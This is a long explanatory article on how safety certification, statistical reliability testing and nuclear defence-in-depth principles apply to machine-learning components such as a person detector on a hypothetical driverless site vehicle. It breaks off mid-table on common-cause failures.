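# Certifying AI systems whose failure modes are only partly known

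## What does certification assume about the ways a system can fail?

In safety certification, a body that did not build the system confirms that it meets set safety requirements for a stated use. Aircraft, railway signals and reactor protection systems all go through some version of this process before they enter service. The developers normally list the ways the system can fail and show how the design prevents each failure or limits the damage, and then someone else checks their work. Machine learning makes that list hard to write, because a trained model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that an engineer wrote and can read.

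Engineers distinguish a failure mode from a hazard. A failure mode is a way a component or system can fail, such as a valve sticking shut. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle with no working brake rolling towards a person. Many failure modes create no hazard, and some hazards arise even when every component works.

### Certificates and safety cases

A certificate names a specific version of a product, the standard or regulation that applied, and the conditions of use the assessors considered. Organisations that write standards do not usually issue certificates. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) leaves that work to independent certification bodies, as IEC (2026) states in the foreword to its revised standard for nuclear control systems. These bodies include the TÜVs, a group of German testing organisations. They assess components against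 IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for safety-related electronics, and people sometimes call this assessment safety certification, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction by the consultancy Gofore.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the harm that software can do depends on what surrounds it. The TÜV organisations' joint AI certification programme, which enters regular operation in 2027, also assesses a system in its specific use, according to TÜV-Verband's November 2026 press release, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

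Safety cases are central to British nuclear regulation. A site's licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for those inspectors, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage in the life of an installation. The licence holder owns the case and keeps legal responsibility for it.

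A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that a loaded works vehicle always stops within four metres, and the evidence might be a record of 200 measured stops on wet and dry floors. The argument explains why those 200 stops can represent every stop the vehicle will make, including those with worn brake pads, on ramps or in winter. Bloomfield and Rushby focus mostly on this connection. They distinguish what a test measured from the useful conclusion drawn from it, and ask for an explicit theory linking the two. They also want the people writing the case to record their own doubts in it, then either refute each doubt or accept it as residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

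ONR expects an adequate safety case to be complete, which means its writers should have considered all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. It also expects them to point out where the case is optimistic, uncertain or weak. These expectations are mostly compatible for a pump or a crane, but they begin to conflict for a trained model, because an honest account of the uncertainty has to include the fact that the list of faults is incomplete.

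### From hazard to requirement to test

The work begins with hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations in which the system, in its surroundings, could cause harm. IEC (2004), a basic guide to functional safety, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm. That requirement describes the safety function, the action the protection system must perform. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe the injury could be (a bruise or a lost hand) and how often people lift the cover. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems working correctly. It includes a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor, but not heat-resistant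 insulation around the motor.

The requirement for the blade ends with a grade, SIL 2. A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how dependable a safety function must be, and the duties of the developers grow with the level. For functions that have to act once a year or less, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when the moment comes. For functions in frequent or constant use it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The instrument maker PR electronics tabulates the ranges:

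| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) expresses the levels as reductions in risk. If an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years.

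With the requirement fixed, engineers design the system and look for ways in which the design could let the requirement down. A common tool is failure mode and effects analysis, a table that takes the components one at a time. A few simplified lines for an ordinary hydraulic brake might read:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose | Leaks | Ageing, abrasion | Brake force drops | Second hydraulic circuit, pressure warning |
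| Pads | Too thin | Wear | Longer stopping distance | Wear sensor, monthly inspection |
| Control valve | Sticks shut | Dirt in the fluid | No braking on command | Spring-operated emergency brake, test before each shift |
| Piston | Jams while braking | Corrosion | Brake drags and overheats | Temperature sensor |

Every line has a cause that engineers can look for and a safeguard they can test. They then verify, by review, analysis and test, that the finished brake meets its requirements. Adding a safeguard can also send them back to analyse new hazards, because the safeguard itself can fail. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then ask what happens when that system fails.

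The list of failure modes behind certification was never complete. In its 2004 guide, IEC conceded that determining every failure mode is impossible in practice for most electronic safety systems. It considered full knowledge possible only for simple arrangements, such as a limit switch that cuts the power to a motor. Harmful omissions tend to occur early in the process. A British study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery, which IEC summarises in the 2022 overview, traced 44 percent of them to the specification and 15 percent to design and implementation. That sample is small, but the pattern is sharper in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, investigators have attributed all accidents of modern aircraft to the process that should have confirmed that the safety requirements covered the hazards, and none to a failure of verification. Before the fatal Boeing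 737 crashes that involved the flight-control software MCAS, the developers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

Certification assumes that people understand how the parts work, that most failure modes therefore follow from the design, and that careful reviewers can find most of the rest by working through that design. This is a weaker assumption than having a perfect list of failure modes. The safety integrity levels exist largely to force such care, requiring more redundancy, more testing and tighter constraints as the level rises.

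### Which standard covers what

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and other sectors have built their own standards on it. IEC 61513 covers instrumentation and control systems important to safety in nuclear power plants. In its third edition, published in June 2026, IEC stresses the need for "complete and precise requirements" derived from the plant's safety goals. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

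The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft of its first part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, sorts AI software into three technology classes. The standard will apply on its own to class I, but to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part of that specification was still at committee stage in April 2026.

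### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A hypothetical driverless vehicle on a nuclear site brakes when a trained detector finds a person in the camera image. It encounters a person in its path ten times a day. It is allowed to fail to brake at most once in 10,000 encounters, which is once in 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

In the column for failures on demand, one failure in 10,000 is at the strict end of SIL 3. But a function that acts ten times a day belongs in the hourly column. At that rate, one failure in 10,000 demands is one in 24,000 hours of round-the-clock operation, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The ratio of one in 10,000 is a safer guide than either label. A failure to brake also may not cause an injury, since the person may step aside or another safeguard may stop the vehicle.

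ISO/IEC (2024), in a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and from AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The detector is inside the safety function, so its errors directly affect the brake. In the failure table, the engineers can enter the detector's failure mode, which is missing a person, and the effect, which is that the vehicle drives on. But they can say little about the causes, whereas for the brake they could list dirt and corrosion.

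Nobody can fully specify a machine-learning component's task the way a data sheet specifies a hose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the question of how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Training images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects that matter serve as the specification instead. This specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect every combination of sensor inputs. To cover the gaps, developers rely on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an answer between the answers for those examples.

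Similar inputs do not always get similar answers. In one demonstration, small changes to many pixels of a photograph of a school bus made AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, label it an ostrich, although the two pictures look identical to people. Such a change is unlikely to happen by accident on a works road, but the experiment shows that an input close to a familiar one is not guaranteed to get the same answer. Training also tends to favor common cases at the expense of rare ones, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong cue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Similarly, a detector trained mostly on workers in orange jackets might rely on the color to recognize them.

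An engineer also cannot open the detector and look for the fault, as one would look for dirt in a valve. The network's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from them which cases the training left out. Requirements for AI often include robustness and explainability, which both bear on these difficulties. Robustness means that a system still behaves as required when inputs or conditions change. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output.

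The National Academies quantify the remaining gap by noting that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures over time. A vehicle approaching a person takes many images, any of which might trigger the brake. It is unclear how much the extra images help, because whatever hides the person in one image may well hide the person in the next.

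In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, machine learning breaks the chain at the specification of how the system works and at verification. General-purpose models also cause a problem earlier in the chain, since their developers do not know the eventual application and so cannot analyse its hazards. The site vehicle avoids that problem because it has one task and one site. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) see a wider break, arguing that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before operation begins. The site vehicle has no driver and no complete specification. Rueß and Burton's concern about determinism applies less to it, because a detector with fixed parameters can give the same answer to the same image every time. However, nobody can say in advance what answer it will give to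 the next image.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unknown failures" is a loose phrase, and it runs together gaps in knowledge that call for different work.

The mildest gap in knowledge is not knowing how often a known failure occurs. The developers know that the detector sometimes misses a crouching person, but not whether this happens once in a hundred encounters or once in a million. Trials can narrow the range, but how far depends on the number of trials.

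With an unknown trigger, developers know the failure mode but not the circumstances that cause it. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and a particular height and angle of the truck relative to the car, all at once. It was already known that a car might fail to respond to an obstacle, but nobody had planned a test for that combination. Once engineers find a trigger, they can retrain the model or keep the vehicle away from those conditions, but the search for triggers has no natural stopping point.

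An unknown mode is a way of failing that nobody has thought of, so any example must come from hindsight. Suppose the developers of the site vehicle have listed two errors, missing a person and reporting a person who is not there. Two workers walk close together, and the detector draws a single box around them. The vehicle brakes, as it should. One worker then steps out of the way, the box follows him, and the vehicle starts moving again and hits the other worker.

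Someone could object that the accident with the two workers can be classified afterwards under "misses a person". The objection has some force, because where an unknown trigger ends and an unknown mode begins depends on how broadly the list of modes is worded. A list with the single entry "injures someone" would be complete but useless. Entries have to be narrow enough to tell an engineer what to test and what to guard against, and a list that detailed will have gaps again. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related distinction between events a design allows for, which engineers often handle well with redundancy and fault tolerance, and events beyond those, which include both true unknowns and threats that somebody dismissed as incredible. The accident belongs to the second group. It would have counted as a success in a test that recorded only whether the vehicle braked, and also under the target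 of one failure to brake in 10,000.

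## How much can testing reveal about failures nobody has seen?

The site vehicle must not fail to brake more than once in 10,000 encounters with a person. Its developers cannot confirm that it meets this limit by inspecting the detector, so they would have to run the vehicle and count its failures. Counting has a large advantage over analysis because it needs no list of failure modes. A failure whose cause nobody has thought of still adds one to the count, as long as somebody notices it. The drawback is that counting requires many trials.

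### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose the vehicle fails in each encounter with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier encounters. It then gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, starts from the same model, in which the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

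To support a claim that the true rate is below p, the developers need a run of successes so long that a vehicle with rate p would rarely manage it. For 95 percent confidence, "rarely" means one time in twenty. Writing C for the confidence, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes 29,956 independent encounters without a failure. One vehicle that has ten encounters a day would need a little over eight years to complete them. When the failure probability is small, dividing 3 by it gives a good estimate of the number of encounters needed at 95 percent confidence.

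| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Time for one vehicle, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8.2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 82 years |

Good systems can also have trouble passing the test. A detector that only just meets the target has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. One that is ten times better than the target still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. A single failure does not rule out the claim, but it raises the required number of encounters to about 47,000, provided the developers do not change the detector.

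### What the count takes for granted

The trials have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that "the reliability of a program" is loose shorthand for its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If the site vehicle collects its encounters between April and September, they will include no snow and few people in winter coats, and the result will be of little use in January.

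The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand encounters with the same forty workers on the same road count as fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because a detector that recognises a worker on Monday will probably recognise him on Tuesday. Ten vehicles could finish the testing in ten months instead of eight years, but they would all run the same detector in the same weather and miss part of the year.

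Simulation can greatly shorten the eight years of calendar time, but testers then have to show that the simulator resembles the road. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could confirm even extreme reliability in a system that receives very few inputs, if each test runs much faster than real time. For one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days would be enough. The site vehicle is closer to this case than most machines, and a simulator that plays one encounter per second would get through 30,000 in under nine hours. However, simulated workers look and move the way programmers imagined them, so a trigger that nobody imagined will probably be missing.

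The third assumption, that the system stays the same, is the hardest to satisfy for trained models. Suppose the vehicle fails in its seventh year, after 25,000 clean encounters. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for the faulty lines and change them. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini warn, the repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be a long run without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining is more drastic because it can change any of the network's parameters, and so can change the detector's output in situations unrelated to the failure.

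Strictly speaking, the count therefore goes back to zero after each retraining. A team that retrains every three months collects about 900 encounters per version from one vehicle, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 300. The team should also replay old recordings through the new model, but this checks only situations the cameras have already recorded. Deciding how much evidence may carry over to a changed system is also a central problem in staged certification, where permission grows step by step.

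### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

One failure in 10,000 demands is a modest target compared with aviation, which usually requires critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

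They then ask what someone with no prior opinion of a system can conclude from a period of perfect operation. Their method is Bayesian, which means that the observer starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it survives another t hours is

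t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Repairing faults as they appear improves a system, but ever more slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each later repair removes a fault that causes failures less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.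 No realistic test programme would find most of these faults, but together they can still affect the system's reliability.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion from classical statistics. For a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel until one failed would still take 114 years.

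They also rule out the obvious way around this problem, building a very reliable system out of moderately reliable parts. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, at least two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the probability could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. To find the actual probability, testers would have to measure joint failures directly, and those must be as rare as failures of the whole system.

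Experiments give little reason to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Person detectors from two different suppliers may well both struggle with a worker half hidden by steam.

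According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Adding evidence about how the system was built

Both arguments consider evidence from testing alone. An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system needs less testing, although Littlewood and Strigini thought those reasons would have to be very strong. In their example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand hours must already believe, before testing, that the median is a million hours.

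Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to use such prior evidence without overstating it. It grew out of work that included *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011). Assessors can rarely defend a full probability distribution over failure rates, but they may be able to defend one statement about them. For example, they may be 90 percent sure, because of how the detector was built, that it fails at most once in 100,000 encounters. They then assume the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

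For the site vehicle, the least favourable case has two parts. With probability 0.9 the failure rate is 10⁻⁵, the worst value that the statement allows. With probability 0.1 it sits just above 10⁻⁴, where it breaks the requirement by the smallest margin and is therefore hardest to expose. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the vehicle meets its target is

0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

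Confidence reaches 95 percent after about 8,300 encounters, which takes one vehicle a little over two years instead of eight. But if the assessors are only 50 percent sure of their statement before testing, they need about 32,700 encounters, slightly more than under the plain formula. If they are already 95 percent sure, they need none. The amount of testing required therefore depends almost entirely on their prior confidence, so the basis for that confidence matters.

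For conventional software, the prior confidence might come from reviews, proofs and the record of earlier products made in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini treat that record as a series of trials. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no knowledge of it should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 percent confidence. Here, a success is a detector that fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, and showing that by testing takes about 300,000 failure-free encounters for each of the eight detectors. The earlier detectors would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. Conservative Bayesian inference is mathematically sound, but the evidence it requires is mostly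 lacking for trained models.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A failure rate does not show how much of the risk comes from causes the developers have not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this share while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of observed failures.

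Suppose the developers of the site vehicle collect 60 cases in which the detector recognised a person late, and sort them by cause:

| Cause of late detection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Low sun | 25 |
| Person partly behind a parked vehicle | 14 |
| Rain on the lens | 9 |
| Person crouching | 5 |
| Steam from a vent | 3 |
| Person carrying a large panel | 1 |
| White overalls against a white wall | 1 |
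| Person on a ladder | 1 |
| Person under a tarpaulin | 1 |

Four causes appear only once among the 60 late detections, so the estimated chance that the next one has a new cause is 4/60, or about 7 percent. The reasoning is that if the 60 cases were shuffled, the last one would have a new cause only if no other case shared that cause, which is true of four of the 60.

The chance falls slowly when there are many rare causes. Suppose 10,000 rare causes together account for a tenth of all late detections, so each causes one in 100,000. After 10,000 late detections, the developers will have met about 950 of these causes. Even if they fix every one, the causes they have not met still account for about 9 percent of the original total, down from 10 percent. Engineers call this pattern a long tail, and road traffic and factory yards both seem to have one.

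The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely people sort the causes of failure. If the developers merged the panel and the tarpaulin into "person partly covered", the estimate would drop from four cases in 60 to two, with no change in the vehicle. It estimates how often something new will happen, but not how bad it will be. It also misses any failure that nobody recorded as one. When the detector enclosed two workers in a single box, the error would not appear in the table because the vehicle braked on time. The unknown hazardous scenarios in car safety standards raise the same difficulty.

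### What driverless mileage has settled

Cars on public roads now provide the largest test of this kind. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the trial formula to traffic deaths. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about twelve and a half years. Many people took the result to mean that road testing could never show whether driverless cars were as safe as human drivers.

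Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven roughly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drives millions more each week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

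| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

When Waymo announced these results in September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal", which is fair for injury crashes on the streets where the cars drove. The percentages imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is such a small count, the true average could plausibly be almost three times as high, but that would still be far below 58. The comparison is imperfect because many human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this among injury crashes but not in the other two rows, where human drivers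 probably look better than they are as a result.

IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, provides independent support in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS also notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The evidence therefore applies only to Waymo.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just give 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

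The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo recalled its cars after they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and is keeping them off freeways until it has a final fix. Driving hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have ruled out that failure.

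Finally, the mileage comes from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because separating the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown. The pooled data give a good estimate of the whole programme's effect on safety, but they cannot show that next month's release is safe, since that release has driven no miles. Waymo does not claim they can, and it bases its decision that a release is "safe enough" on a safety case, with the crash data as a check afterwards.

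### How the targets compare with classifier error rates

Trained classifiers fail far more often per image than any of these targets allow. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, found that the best image classifiers of the time were wrong more than once in 100 uses, even when the right answer only had to be among their top five guesses. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, put typical error rates between one in ten and one in a thousand, depending on the task. Even the lowest of these error rates is ten times the SIL 4 limit. Classifiers have improved since then, but the National Academies' 5 percent error rate for ImageNet is from 2025.

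Lohn also converts the rates into hours. A system that classifies ten images per second handles 36,000 an hour. The least strict numerical level in aviation allows one error in 1,000 hours, and to meet it the system would need to be 99.999997 percent accurate. That standard is too strict for the site vehicle, because it takes many images of each person.

As with the three program versions, how much the repeated images help depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose the detector misses a person in one image out of 100, and the vehicle takes 20 images as it approaches. If the misses were independent, all 20 images would fail together once in 10⁴⁰ encounters, which is not credible. If the misses always come together, the vehicle fails once in 100 encounters, a hundred times too often. The developers cannot tell from the error rate per image where the detector lies between these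 extremes, so they have to test whole encounters.

Developers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. A benchmark score usually counts every wrong label equally, but in automatic braking, missing a person is much worse than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold at which a pedestrian detector reports a person would reduce the misses, but the vehicle would keep stopping for traffic cones. The change would help least with people who are barely visible in the image.

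## How does nuclear engineering guard against failures it has not foreseen?

Nuclear engineers learned early that they could not measure by testing how often a reactor's protection fails, because that would mean melting down thousands of reactors. They also could not count on a complete list of failure modes. They still search for failure modes as thoroughly as they can, but they also design the plant so that many failures they have not foreseen will do little harm.

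### Five levels of protection

Nuclear engineering guards against unforeseen failures mainly through defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides it into five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Robust design, high-quality construction, operating limits |
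| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Monitoring, limitation and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems, emergency procedures |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of a severe accident | Equipment for a melting core, guidelines for managing the accident |
| 5 | Limit harm to people after a large release | Emergency response |

The IAEA expects the safety margins in this scheme to make up for "incomplete knowledge" of how accidents begin and develop, and for broken equipment and human error. The fourth level is the clearest example, because designers who trusted their analysis completely would stop at the third, where their safety systems would handle every accident on the list. The thick containment building around a reactor holds in radioactive material regardless of why the fuel melted, as long as the pressure and temperature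 inside stay within the building's limits.

On the site vehicle, an early layer might be a route that rarely crosses a footpath, and a later one might be a speed limit low enough that a collision bruises a person instead of killing them. The speed limit helps even if the detector misses someone for a reason nobody has considered.

### Planning for a failure without naming its cause

The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to do its job even when any one of its components fails. IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* applies this rule to each group of equipment that has to deal with a given accident. Engineers assume that each component has failed in turn and check that the others are enough. They can therefore check how the plant would behave without a pump even if they don't know why the pump might stop.

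Meeting the criterion takes redundancy, meaning more equipment than the job requires. The EPR, a large European reactor, has four separate sets of emergency cooling equipment. If one is down for maintenance, another fails, and a third is pumping water into the broken pipe that started the accident, the fourth can still cool the core. Similarly, if four sensors measure the same pressure and the reactor shuts down only when at least two detect a problem, a single faulty sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

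Spare equipment is of little use if the same fire destroys all of it. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. Cables for main and spare equipment ran close together, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with pumps not intended for emergencies. American rules have since required redundant cables to be kept apart by distance or fire barriers, a practice called separation.

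Separating pumps does not help if they all have the same design fault, so engineers also use diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. A pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, can stop its chain reaction either with control rods or by adding boron to the cooling water. Engineers also leave safety margins. A pressurised-water reactor typically runs at about 155 bar in a vessel designed for about 172 bar.

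Control rods are the classic example of fail-safe design. They absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and electromagnets hold them above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, whether the protection system cut the current, a cable broke, or something happened that no analyst had imagined. In boiling-water reactors, the rods enter from below, driven by stored pressure that is released by valves that open when power is lost.

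The rods do not drop if a failure keeps the current flowing. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system sent a shutdown signal, but both breakers that should have cut the current stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

Each principle therefore covers some failures without any knowledge of their cause, but depends on another kind of knowledge:

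| Principle | What it covers, whatever the cause | What designers still have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single-failure criterion, redundancy | A failure confined to one component or set | That the failure will not spread to the others |
| Separation | Damage confined to one place | How far a fire, flood or explosion can reach |
| Diversity | A fault confined to one design | What the different designs have in common |
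| Safety margin | A modest error in the expected load or strength | How large the error could be |
| Fail-safe design | Loss of power or signal | Which state is safe |

### When shutting down is not enough

Fail-safe design needs a safe state that the system can reach and stay in without help. A reactor does not quite have one. The rods stop the chain reaction, but the radioactive material that it has produced keeps decaying and giving off heat. A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

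P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where T is how long the reactor ran and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. For a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 7 MW |

Thirty megawatts of heat boils away about 13 kilograms of water every second. That water has to be replaced, which in most plants takes pumps, valves and electricity.

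When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. The owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres. The water disabled most of the generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries. Without sustained cooling, the cores of all three reactors melted.

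The plant had redundancy and even some diversity, because a few of its generators used air instead of seawater for cooling. Two of these survived the wave but could not deliver power, since the water had flooded the electrical panels that connected them. A third, at reactor 6, kept running and helped save reactors 5 and 6.

A fail-safe design caused one of the losses. Reactor 1 had a condenser that could remove heat without pumps. Its designers had worried about a broken pipe leaking radioactive steam, so they made the control circuit close the condenser's valves whenever it lost power. That is safe when a pipe has broken, but on 11 March the pipe was intact, and closing the valves shut off cooling that the reactor needed.

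The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was partly foreseen. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a wave there could exceed 15 metres, but did not act on the result in time. Even without that calculation, a plant with watertight switchgear or a power supply on higher ground would have fared better. In light of the accident, the IAEA revised its design requirements to include margins against natural hazards worse than the design assumed, and connections that let crews plug in mobile equipment.

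The site vehicle is easier to make safe than a reactor, because it produces no decay heat after it stops. Stopping is usually safe, though not on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

### Why failures arrive together

Redundancy is worth as much as the independence of the parts. For two components A and B, the probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If two pumps fail independently, the failure of one does not change the chance that the other will fail. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together once in a million. But one pump's failure is evidence of a problem that could also affect the other, such as dirty fuel, a flooded room or a mistake that a maintenance crew made on both, so it raises the chance that the second pump will fail too. When several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it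 a common-cause failure. At Salem, for example, poor maintenance had affected both breakers.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. If β is 5 percent for the pumps, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that both fail separately adds only (0.95 × 10⁻³)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

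| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
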